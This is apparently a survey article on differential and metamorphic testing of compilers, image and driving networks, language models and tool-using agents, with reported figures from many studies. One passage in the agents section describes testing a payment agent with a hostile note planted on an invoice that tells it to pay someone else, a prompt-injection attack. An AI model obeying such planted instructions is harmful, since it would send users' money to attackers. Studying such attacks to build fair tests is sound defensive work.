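Anthropic's ordinary evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may not detect a dropped token. Rare failures are also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a bug spoils one answer in 100. On a test of 1,000 questions, the bug would lower the score by about 8 correct answers, but the score would typically vary by about 13 between sets of questions even without the bug. Comparing top-k lists would reveal every dropped token in the test.

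The investigation was also slow because the three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic switched to exact top-k, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and said it would run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

### Google's tests of the same compiler

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports that XLA:TPU had nearly 200,000 test cases. The tests still missed silent errors because the compiler can combine operations, divide up data and arrange memory in too many ways to test them all.

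Google already had a tool that tried many of these options on real workloads to find the fastest. All the options should give nearly the same output, so its engineers added a check that compares each option's output with that of the compiler's default. The check adds almost no work, and it can find bugs in options that the compiler doesn't yet use by default. Like a comparison of optimization levels, it misses faults that affect every option. Google's randomly generated tests can catch those faults because they compare the chip's output with that of a separate, unoptimized reference program.

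Google also uses AI agents to read the compiler's code, write tests and propose fixes, which people must approve. Some of the agents' tests break the rules of the operations they use, for example by starting a sum from a number other than zero. The reference program and the compiled code may then disagree without either being wrong. Other agents check for this and correct the test generator instead of reporting a compiler bug. By November 2026, Google's engineers had resolved more than 142 compiler bugs found with these methods, and another 103 findings were under review.

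## Image classifiers and driving systems tested with altered inputs

Even when a framework runs a network correctly, the network may have learned the wrong thing. C compilers have a published standard, but no document lists every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian, or the right steering angle for every view of a road. The same code produces both right and wrong answers, and the mistake lies in the weights, not in a faulty line of code. Developers can correct it only indirectly, usually by changing the training data or the network's design and retraining it.

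Testers can still use relations between inputs, because a slightly darker photograph of a road shows the same road. They can also compare the outputs of networks trained for the same task.

### Searching for images that divide similar networks

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied differential testing to 15 neural networks, three for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits, labelling photographs, steering a car, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps.

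Accurate networks rarely disagree on ordinary inputs, so DeepXplore searches for inputs that divide them. It starts from an input x that all three networks put in the same class, c. It picks one network, j, and changes the input to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x),

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and the sum covers every network except j. The score rises when network j moves away from the original answer while the others keep it. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron (one of the network's small computing units) that no earlier test has activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims.

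Suppose all three networks give "car" a probability of 0.9, and λ₁ is 1. Without the last term, the score is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a darker image lowers network j's probability to 0.3 and the others' to 0.85, the score rises to 1.4. To find such an image, DeepXplore calculates the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the image that raises the score fastest. It then changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats the process, leaving the networks' weights unchanged.

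An unrestricted search might turn a photograph into meaningless noise. DeepXplore therefore allows only certain changes, such as brightening or darkening the whole image, covering part of it with a rectangle, or adding black specks like dirt on a lens.

| Task | Inputs causing disagreement, from 2,000 starting inputs (range over three networks) |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827–1,968 |
| Photographs | 1,969–1,996 |
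| Steering | 1,720–1,930 |
| Malicious PDF files | 789–1,253 |
| Malicious Android apps | 2,000 |

In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same image. Counts of such errors show how easily a search can find inputs that cause them, but not how often a car would meet those inputs.

DeepXplore can't find a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues considered this a minor problem because developers usually build and train networks independently. But Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs shared mistakes, and the three steering networks had similar designs and learned from the same recordings.

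One experiment traced a failure to its source in the training data. Pei and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the 9s in a set of digit images as 1s, then trained one network on this set and another on the correct labels. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the first network classified as 1 and the second as 9. By searching for the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. However, a developer with corrupted data may not have a network trained on correct labels for comparison.

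### The same road in rain and fog

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) used metamorphic testing instead, so it needed only one network at a time. It tested three networks that had done well in a self-driving contest run by Udacity, an online education company. Each network converted camera images into a steering angle. DeepTest changed the brightness or contrast of the images, blurred, shifted, scaled, slanted or rotated them, or added artificial rain or fog. The basic relation was that the steering angle should stay nearly the same after these changes.

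Requiring exactly the same angle would cause many false alarms, because a car can safely follow a road at slightly different angles. DeepTest's rule was

(h − t)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where h is the human driver's angle for the original image, t is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. Strictly speaking, this is not a metamorphic relation, because it compares the network with a human instead of with its own earlier output. It assumes that the human's angle for the original image is still right after the change.

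The constant λ sets the tolerance, and Tian and colleagues used λ = 5 for their main results. One network, Chauffeur, had an MSE of 0.06 on a scale where 25 degrees counts as 1, so the rule allowed a difference of √(5 × 0.06) × 25, or nearly 14 degrees. For the simple changes (everything except rain, fog and combinations), the three networks together violated the rule 23,391 times at λ = 1, 330 times at λ = 5, and 3 times at λ = 10.

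Tian and colleagues also excluded simple changes that altered the average error by more than 0.03, because some changes, such as a large rotation, can change the correct steering angle. This reduces false alarms, but it could exclude a harmless change that the network handles badly on most images.

| Change to the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 |
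| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combinations of changes | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Of the 6,339 violations, 65% came from Rambo in fog, and these may all be signs of one weakness. Researchers can't count the separate faults by their fixes, as they could with compiler bugs, because a network has no list of fixes.

Tian and colleagues checked the violations by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. They described this check as subjective and approximate.

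### Random points that hid obstacles from Apollo

Zhou and Sun (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, tested Baidu's Apollo, software that controlled cars on public roads, unlike the contest networks. They examined the part that finds obstacles using LiDAR, a sensor that measures its surroundings with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points.

Apollo uses a map to mark a region of interest, the road and junctions where the car could drive. According to Baidu's specification, a filter removes all points outside this region, and a neural network then looks for obstacles among the rest. Zhou and Sun's relation was that adding a few random points outside the region must not make an obstacle inside it disappear. If O is the set of obstacles Apollo detects in the original data and O′ is the set it detects after the points are added, then

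O ⊆ O′.

In practice, they checked only that the number of obstacles didn't fall. This is a weaker test, because it misses cases where one obstacle disappears and a false one appears. They used 1,000 frames (single snapshots of the point cloud) for each number of added points, and a frame normally contained more than 100,000 points.

| Random points added | Frames in which Apollo detected fewer obstacles |
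|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 (33.5%) |

Adding ten points to one frame made Apollo miss a pedestrian, and adding 1,000 to another made it miss three cars. Zhou and Sun compare the added points to sensor noise or small particles in the air, and argue that an insect 100 metres away should not stop a car from detecting a pedestrian in front of it.

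Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Eight days later, a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried the same type of LiDAR sensor that Apollo used. The sensor's manufacturer said that the sensor could detect Herzberg clearly but that Uber's software determined how the data was used. Zhou and Sun concluded from their Apollo tests that driving software could misinterpret good sensor data. They had no access to Uber's system, so their results don't show what caused the crash.

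Apollo's team confirmed the error the day after the crash. The team suggested fine-tuning the models with data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing data to the training set.

This relation is more reliable than DeepTest's because it follows from Baidu's specification. But Zhou and Sun tested single frames and left out the step that tracks obstacles over time, which might recover an obstacle that the network misses in one frame. The violation rates therefore don't estimate how often an Apollo car would fail to detect a pedestrian.

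In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) changed the brightness of particular regions of driving scenes and found that Apollo's obstacle detection became inconsistent.

### When the altered image is not a fair test

A network's failure on an altered image matters less if the image could never occur or if people can't tell what it shows. *DeepTest* acknowledges that its artificial rain and fog may not match real weather. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites earlier work by Riccio and Tonella, who asked people to judge images that had caused failures. The images were more likely to be invalid when the network was good, so as networks improve, a growing share of the failures these tools find may be false alarms.

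An unrealistic test can still reveal a real weakness. Zhou and Sun describe how researchers at a Fraunhofer centre in Maryland tested simulated drones by rotating everything around them. A drone should behave the same way after the rotation, but some had trouble landing. The researchers had forgotten to rotate the sun, so a shadow now fell on the landing pad. The two scenes weren't equivalent, but real landing pads also have shadows. The researchers responded by fitting a vision sensor that was less sensitive to light.

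### How many violations drivers confirm

By 2025, researchers were using language models to write the relations. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 110 traffic rules from Germany and California. For example, a model turned a rule about red lights into the relation that a car should slow down if a red light appears as it approaches a junction. An image editor then added the light to a real photograph, and a video model made a short clip from the result.

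AutoMT made 46 kinds of change, compared with nine in a set the researchers compiled from earlier work. But automatic checks accepted only 41% of its altered tests for Germany and 48% for California, mainly because the image editor often failed to make the requested change.

Liang and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers to judge 118 pairs of clips that had passed the checks. The drivers rated whether the network's predicted speed or steering was reasonable after the change.

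| | Drivers saw a failure | Drivers saw no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers confirmed about two-thirds of the violations (29.3 out of 44.1). The relations caught about 61% of the failures the drivers saw (29.3 out of 48.3). In one false alarm, a network kept its speed after the editor added snow, and the drivers thought the speed was still safe. In one missed failure, a network slowed down for a red light, as the relation required, but the drivers expected it to stop.

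These figures are much worse than DeepTest's 2% false alarms, but the two checks are hard to compare. DeepTest's own developers did the checking and used a wide tolerance. The drivers in the AutoMT study were outsiders, but their judgments are also a weak oracle, because they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (a score of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

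The study also provides little evidence about the driving systems now on the road, because it tested six fairly simple networks, including Epoch, which DeepTest had tested eight years earlier. Other current work focuses on one part of the system, such as traffic light detection in *TigAug* (2025).

### The dispute over neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. This is almost useless for a network, because any input runs nearly all the code. In the DeepXplore experiments, ten random inputs were enough to run every line. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

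coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on some test) / (all neurons).

With t set at 0.75, the same ten inputs covered less than 34% of the neurons in every network. Pei and colleagues argued that neurons tend to detect different features, so inputs that activate more neurons should test more of what the network has learned. DeepTest used neuron coverage to choose combinations of image changes, and the resulting images covered roughly twice as many neurons as the originals.

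*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) criticised the measure, arguing that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from searching for inputs that fool the network. DeepXplore's results on handwritten digits fit this argument. In three experiments, it found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements without the coverage term in its score, but 776, 680 and 658 with it. Pei and colleagues explain that the term favours variety over quantity, and the images generated with it did differ more from the originals.

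In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage directly. They took two standard methods for fooling networks and added a term that pushed more neurons to activate. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks and measured how coverage related to test quality.

| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
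|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images looked | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a test generator, though they don't conclude that it is useless. Their evidence for the warning is strong, but it is weaker on whether coverage could help testers notice that a set of ordinary images lacks variety, because all their tests came from attacks on the network.

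Researchers later tried to describe neurons' activity in more detail. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, a measure based on how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026) that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set still contains the original tests.

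Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In this example, starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real sets of images, the score varied by up to 10.4%. They also found that a network's last layer contributed over 89% of the score, which made it a poor measure of the other layers.

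The dispute is hard to settle because, as Kim and colleagues note, researchers still have no comprehensive collection of real neural network faults to compare the measures against. Most studies count inputs designed to fool a network, which are only one kind of failure. Even so, researchers continue to use coverage measures for image recognition, as in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025).

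### Whether retraining repairs the behaviour

Developers usually respond to a violation by adding the failing inputs to the training data, but these inputs then need correct labels. DeepXplore labels each input with the majority answer of the networks it compares. Pei and colleagues added 100 of its images to 60,000 training digits and trained three networks further. This improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding the same number of random or conventional attack images. But if most of the networks were wrong about an image, retraining would train all of them on the wrong label.

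Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on its original training data plus two-thirds of a set of images with artificial rain and fog, then tested it on the remaining third.

| Mean squared error | Original images | Images with rain | Images with fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| After retraining | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The retrained network had not seen these exact images, so it had done more than memorize answers. But the training and test images came from the same drive and had the same artificial effects, so many test images probably looked almost identical to training images. The experiment doesn't show that Epoch would do better in real fog, or in snow.

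Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether retraining a network on failures found by one method also repairs failures found by another. They used nine image classifiers and two kinds of test generator. One kind followed gradients to fool the network, and the other altered images at random and kept changes that raised neuron coverage. Retraining on failures from either kind did not repair the failures found by the other.

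An earlier study had suggested that retraining on the gradient methods' failures didn't repair those found by the coverage-guided generator because the generator could rotate and blur images, while the gradient methods could only change pixel values. Yang and colleagues limited the generator to changing pixel values too, but the retraining still didn't repair the failures the generator found. To learn whether retraining has fixed more than the tested cases, developers therefore need to test the new network with a method they didn't use to produce the training images.

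## Language models tested with altered prompts

A tester can easily collect a million sentences to test a language model, but someone has to decide the right answer for each. Metamorphic testing avoids that step. However, text is harder to alter safely than a photograph of a road, because changing one word can change what a sentence means.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks, such as translation and detecting fake news. They implemented 36 of them in a tool, LLMorph, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tests covered four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another, scoring how positive or negative a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things.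 Each prompt contained instructions and a text, and LLMorph altered only the text.

### Three relations with examples

Many relations require the answer to stay the same after a change such as adding random spaces to the text. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a paper about the tool, reports an example. GPT-4o was given the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked to name geological features formed by glaciers. It had to use only the information given and write "unknown" if it couldn't answer. It wrote "unknown", but when LLMorph added spaces to the text, it wrote "cirque". Glaciers do carve cirques, but the sentence doesn't mention this, so "unknown" was right.

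A metamorphic relation can also require the answer to change. If a relationship between two people runs in only one direction, swapping their names in the prompt must reverse the answer. For example, if the prompt asks how Charles II was related to Charles I, the answer is "son". When the names are swapped, the answer must become "father".

In sentiment analysis, a tester may know only which way the score should change. Adding an emphasising adverb must move the score further from neutral. If a model gives "The film was good" a score of 0.6, where 0 is neutral and 1 is as positive as possible, it must give "The film was extremely good" a higher score.

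### Violations with and without a change

On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. GPT-4 did best with 14%, followed by Llama 3 with 18% and Hermes 2 with 21%. The differences between relations were much larger:

| Change to the text | Required effect on the answer | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same answer | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | Same answer | 10% |
| Added spaces | Same answer | 12% |
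| Added emphasising adverbs | Stronger sentiment | 14% |
| Paraphrase | Same answer | 17% |
| Keywords removed | Different answer | 39% |
| Names swapped in a one-way relation | Reversed relation | 80% |

The first row is a control, because random sampling can produce two different answers to the same prompt. The rows cover different mixes of tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but its 10% rate suggests that many violations of the other relations had little to do with the altered text.

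Cho and colleagues consider randomness a minor concern. They reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times. Counting the original run, 28% failed all ten times and most failed at least six times, so many violations are repeatable. But more than a third failed five times or fewer, and they didn't rerun the tests that had passed.

### Where the false alarms came from

Three of the researchers also judged a sample of 967 violations by hand (the paper's introduction gives the number as 937). About 62% were real failures. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

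The most common cause was an alteration that changed the meaning too much or too little. One relation requires the answer to stay the same when a word is misspelled, but LLMorph changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Replacing "great" with "superb" shouldn't change the answer to most questions, but it can correctly raise a sentiment score. Hermes 2, one of the models under test, wrote the paraphrases and other complex alterations, and the researchers made only preliminary checks of its work. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a changed answer as a verified failure only if the altered text passes a check of its meaning.

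A prompt may also have two acceptable answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model could answer "successor" to one prompt and "father" to the other without making a mistake. This problem makes the 80% figure for swapped names hard to interpret. When Cho and colleagues compared the models' original answers in those tests with the dataset's labels, 87% counted as wrong, more likely because the comparison rejected many good answers than because the models were so bad at the task. However, the paper also lists swapping names among the relations with many violations and few false alarms.

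The comparison itself can be wrong because two answers may use different words for the same thing. For free-text answers, LLMorph uses a small language model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Two answers count as the same if their similarity score is above 0.8 and as different if it is below 0.4. The score is therefore part of the oracle, and its mistakes lead to wrong verdicts. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the score didn't match "unknown" with another way of expressing it. The researchers chose thresholds that kept 75% of the real failures in a trial set, knowingly missing the other 25%. The task of deciding whether one statement follows from another didn't have these problems, because the model had to pick one of three fixed labels.

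Rerunning a test helps with only some of these false alarms. Of those caused by a bad alteration, 46% recurred in all ten runs, since the altered text was just as bad each time. False alarms caused by the comparison of answers recurred in all ten runs at most 11% of the time. But only 21% of real failures recurred in all ten runs, so a tester who kept only the violations that recurred every time would discard most real failures.

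### An estimate of the real failure rate

Multiplying the violation rate by the share of real failures gives

0.18 × 0.62 ≈ 0.11,

or about one test in nine. For GPT-4 alone, the figure is about 9%.

This assumes that the reviewed violations are representative, which is doubtful. The researchers drew up to three from every combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with few violations counted as much as one with thousands. Suppose relation A has 800 violations, 25% of them real, and relation B has 100, 90% of them real. Sampling both equally would give an estimate of 57.5% real, but the true share is 290 out of 900, or 32%. In the actual study, the estimate could be too high or too low, because false alarms were most common in relation naming, which had the highest violation rate, and in question answering, which had the lowest.

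Nor is 11% the share of wrong answers. It is the share of tests in which a relation exposed at least one wrong answer, and relations miss many. Cho and colleagues compared the tests with the correct answers in the datasets:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in 37% of tests, and the relation failed in only about a quarter of those. A model that misunderstands a passage will often misunderstand the altered version in the same way. A question that passes one relation may fail another, so using several relations should catch more wrong answers. Some acceptable answers didn't match the labels, so the true share of wrong answers is probably below 37%. In the 11% of tests where the original answer was right but the relation failed, the answer to the altered text was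 probably wrong, but the datasets had no label to check it against.

### Whether newer models are steadier

This study used the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models appear much more consistent on questions with one clear answer, but research on them has used other tasks and alterations, so the rates can't be compared directly.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam, with no special instructions, with instructions to act as an expert, and with a fixed answer format. It changed the instructions and left the questions alone, the reverse of what LLMorph does. The results are average scores, but they limit how many answers can have changed between prompts. Each question has one right answer, so if a model gave different answers under two prompts, at least one was wrong. GPT-5 got 1.2% of the questions wrong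 with one prompt and 1.4% with each of the others, so its answers differed on at most 2.8% of questions between any two prompts. The same calculation gives limits of 4.3% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) used models, including GPT-5.4, to judge whether programmers had reorganised code without breaking it. The models' verdicts mostly stayed the same after harmless edits to the code, such as extra comments or unused variables. However, the models may have seen some of the examples in training, and the edits might not have been enough to disguise them.

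Changes in file format have caused far more inconsistency. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) uploaded the same information as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV to four services that read documents with a language model. In 41% of cases, the decision varied with the format. In one example, GPT-4o correctly gave two patients equal priority when their records were in plain text, but gave one priority on the basis of their jobs when the records were in a CSV file.

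Part of that 41% is randomness, because some services often changed their decision when given the same file again. But the errors clustered in CSV files, so the format also mattered. Average scores can hide such changes when a model is less accurate. On medical exam questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 55% with Markdown and 57% with JSON, but 16% of its answers differed between the two formats. The other models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long, were also small or old by 2026.

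Wording still has a large effect on the newest models when a task has no single right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature from another planet and scored how unusual it was. Across six wordings of the request, the average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra. Each average comes from only ten responses. The figures also don't give a violation rate, because a different creature isn't a wrong answer.

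Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't reliably make it more consistent when a prompt is reworded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models scored how well a robot's recorded movements met differently worded versions of an instruction. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so.

### Relations for agents

An agent that uses tools can word its reply differently, or take different steps, and still do the job. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, therefore compares the results of its actions. If one request asks for a meeting "tomorrow" and another gives the date, both should leave the same meeting in the calendar. Let S be the final state after the original request, S′ the state after the reworded one, and v a check that returns 1 if the agent has met the goal and 0 if not. The relation is

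v(S) = v(S′).

This version still needs an oracle, because v contains the right result. A tester without one could compare the two calendars directly.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gupta's agents succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) on the original requests and 141 of 160 (88.1%) on the most heavily altered ones. Each set of runs covered 20 tasks. Some alterations added irrelevant details or a correction partway through the request, which made the task harder as well as changing its wording. Half of the runs included simulated tool failures.

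Other relations concern how an agent does the task. Zheng and colleagues describe one for agents in simulated homes. Certain changes to a scene shouldn't make a more efficient plan possible, so if the agent finds one after the change, its original plan was inefficient. An ordinary test would have counted the original run as a success. The same survey covers a tool called AgentAssay, which allows for randomness by returning "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail.

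Checking that two requests describe the same task is harder than it looks. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice. Adding a hostile note to the invoice that tells the agent to pay someone else is a fair test, because the correct payee hasn't changed. Replacing the payee on the invoice creates a different task, so an agent that pays the new payee has done nothing wrong.

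Adding the note changes the text more than replacing the payee does, so a filter based on text similarity tends to make the wrong choice. Shahriyar and colleagues tested such filters with four similarity models. The filters accepted 75–100% of the edits that changed the task and rejected 24–45% of the valid hostile notes. Under one filter, a Mistral model seemed vulnerable on all 64 tasks, but valid attacks had succeeded on only 26. Their alternative is to list the facts that define the task, such as the payee, amount and currency, and check before each run that the edit has not changed them. This works well for invoices, but someone has to write the list, which would be much harder for an open-ended request.

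### Responding when there is no line to repair

As with image classifiers, the cause of a violation may lie in the model's weights, and developers may never have seen the training data, as Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*. They can still change the software around the model, for example by rewriting the instructions or filtering the output.

Restricting a model's choices can also make its output more consistent when a prompt is reworded. *MobiAgent* (2026) compared two planners for a household robot, both based on GPT-5.4. For three wordings of a request to throw away trash, the planner that wrote its steps freely produced plans of 6, 12 and 3 steps, while the planner that had to choose each step from a fixed list produced 12 steps every time. Over four tasks, the average gap between the longest and shortest plan was 3.25 steps for the first planner and 1 for the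 second. The more consistent plans were not necessarily better.

If the violations follow a pattern, developers can avoid the inputs that cause them. Zhang and colleagues reduced decision changes by up to 44% by choosing which file format to send to each service. Voting over several answers helped much less.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on selected examples, which changes its weights. Zheng and colleagues cite one project that used metamorphic relations to generate examples that provoked biased answers, then fine-tuned models on those examples to make the models more resistant to bias. Developers need to check a model fine-tuned this way with relations they didn't use in training, since retraining image classifiers on failures found by one method didn't fix those found by another.

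Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations and rerunning them whenever the model or its instructions change. False alarms do less harm in this comparison because many of them will recur in both versions, and the developer is looking for a rise in the violation rate that is larger than chance would explain. On 1,000 tests, a rate of 18% typically varies by about 1.2 percentage points, so an increase to 19% would be little evidence of a real change.

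A fall in the violation rate doesn't always mean a model has improved, because a model that gave the same wrong answer to every version of a question would have a rate of zero. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò et al., 2026) tested seven open models on reworded science problems. The most stable, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had stable scores in 80% of tests, but its solutions resembled the reference solutions less than Hermes-4-70B's did, which was stable in only 51%. The study used just 19 problems and measured text similarity instead of checking the answers, so it is weak evidence about these particular models.

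Cho and colleagues suggest that developers can also use violations to decide which answers people should check first. In their tests, the original answer was wrong in about 48% of the cases where a relation failed, compared with 34% where it held. Checking violations first would therefore find errors faster than checking at random, but checking only violations would miss most of the wrong answers.

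## Language models compared with one another

A tester can also run a differential test on language models by asking several of them the same question or having each write the same program. This can expose a mistake that one model repeats however the tester words the prompt, provided the other models don't make the same mistake.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used language models to translate code and accepted one translation that was silently wrong. The engineers found the error only because they tried a second model to save money, and its translation behaved differently. Agreement between the two models would have been weaker evidence than their disagreement, because models share training data.

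### How often an agreed answer is wrong

The value of agreement between two models depends on how often they make the same mistake. As a hypothetical example, suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If their wrong answers match in a tenth of those cases, they agree on a wrong answer for 0.1% of questions. They agree on the right answer for 81%, so about 0.1% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

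Now suppose the models are both wrong on the same 5% of questions, and their wrong answers match on 60% of those. They agree on a wrong answer for 3% of all questions and on the right answer for 85%, so 3.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong (3 out of 88).

In general, let e be each model's error rate, j the share of questions that both get wrong, and s the share of those on which their wrong answers match. Then

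share of agreed answers that are wrong = js / (1 − 2e + j + js),

share of one model's errors that the comparison exposes = 1 − js/e.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 0.1% | 3% |
| Models disagree | 18.9% | 12% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| One model's errors that the comparison exposes | 99% | 70% |

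A tester without the right answers can observe only how often the models disagree. Models that share errors disagree less, so they look more reliable even though each is wrong just as often. The problem is worse with yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers always match. If each model is wrong on 10% of such questions and both are wrong on 5%, the comparison exposes only half of each model's errors.

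### Disagreement between generated programs

With programs, a tester can measure disagreement by running them. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), one model writes several programs from the same description, and they differ because the model samples its output at random. Valentin and colleagues define incoherence as the probability that two of these programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. The model's error on the task is the probability that one of its programs gives a wrong output on such an input. They prove that

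incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. So if the programs disagree on 12% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 6%, even if they tend to fail together. But incoherence, the rate at which programs written by the same model disagree, sets no upper limit on the error, since a model that writes the same wrong program every time has an incoherence of zero.

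Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on 426 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection and 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers ran these programs on 1,000 inputs, made by altering the test inputs supplied with the task, and used reference programs to measure the true error.

| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
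|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Error | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| Tasks with errors that incoherence flagged | 69% | 66% |
| Error on tasks with zero incoherence | 18.7% | 4.7% |

On MBPP, the guaranteed minimum error of 6% was a fifth of the true error. Even on tasks where the comparison found no disagreement, almost a fifth of the outputs were wrong. Vague task descriptions may explain some of this, if all the programs followed one reasonable reading and the reference followed another. Vagueness can also cause false alarms. Valentin and colleagues' claim that their method has no false positives assumes that each input has exactly one right output.

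With GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs flagged 40% of the tasks with errors, comparing ten flagged 72%, and comparing fifty flagged 81%, at five times the cost of ten. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81%. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised it only from 68% to 74%.

Valentin and colleagues propose ranking models by incoherence on tasks that have no reference program. Ranking models by the share of tasks with no incoherence closely matched ranking them by the share with no error (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). However, the temperature result suggests that a developer could improve a model's rank by making its programs less varied, without making any of them more correct.

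*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) treats programs sampled from one model as independent attempts, although they are less independent than that because the same weights produced them all. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compared programs from different models on HumanEval+, which has more thorough tests than HumanEval. The pass rate on tests that the comparison hadn't used was 95.2% when all the programs behaved alike and 52.9% when they disagreed. Agreement clearly predicted correctness, though part of the gap arises because models tend to agree on easy tasks and get them right.

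A tester could also compare a program with a model's formal statement of what the output must satisfy, but the two may not be independent. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example in which the program and a separately generated statement contain the same mistake.

### Measuring shared wrong answers

Two models that make errors independently and are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so high agreement alone doesn't show that they share mistakes. Two studies from 2025 tried to remove the effect of accuracy on agreement.

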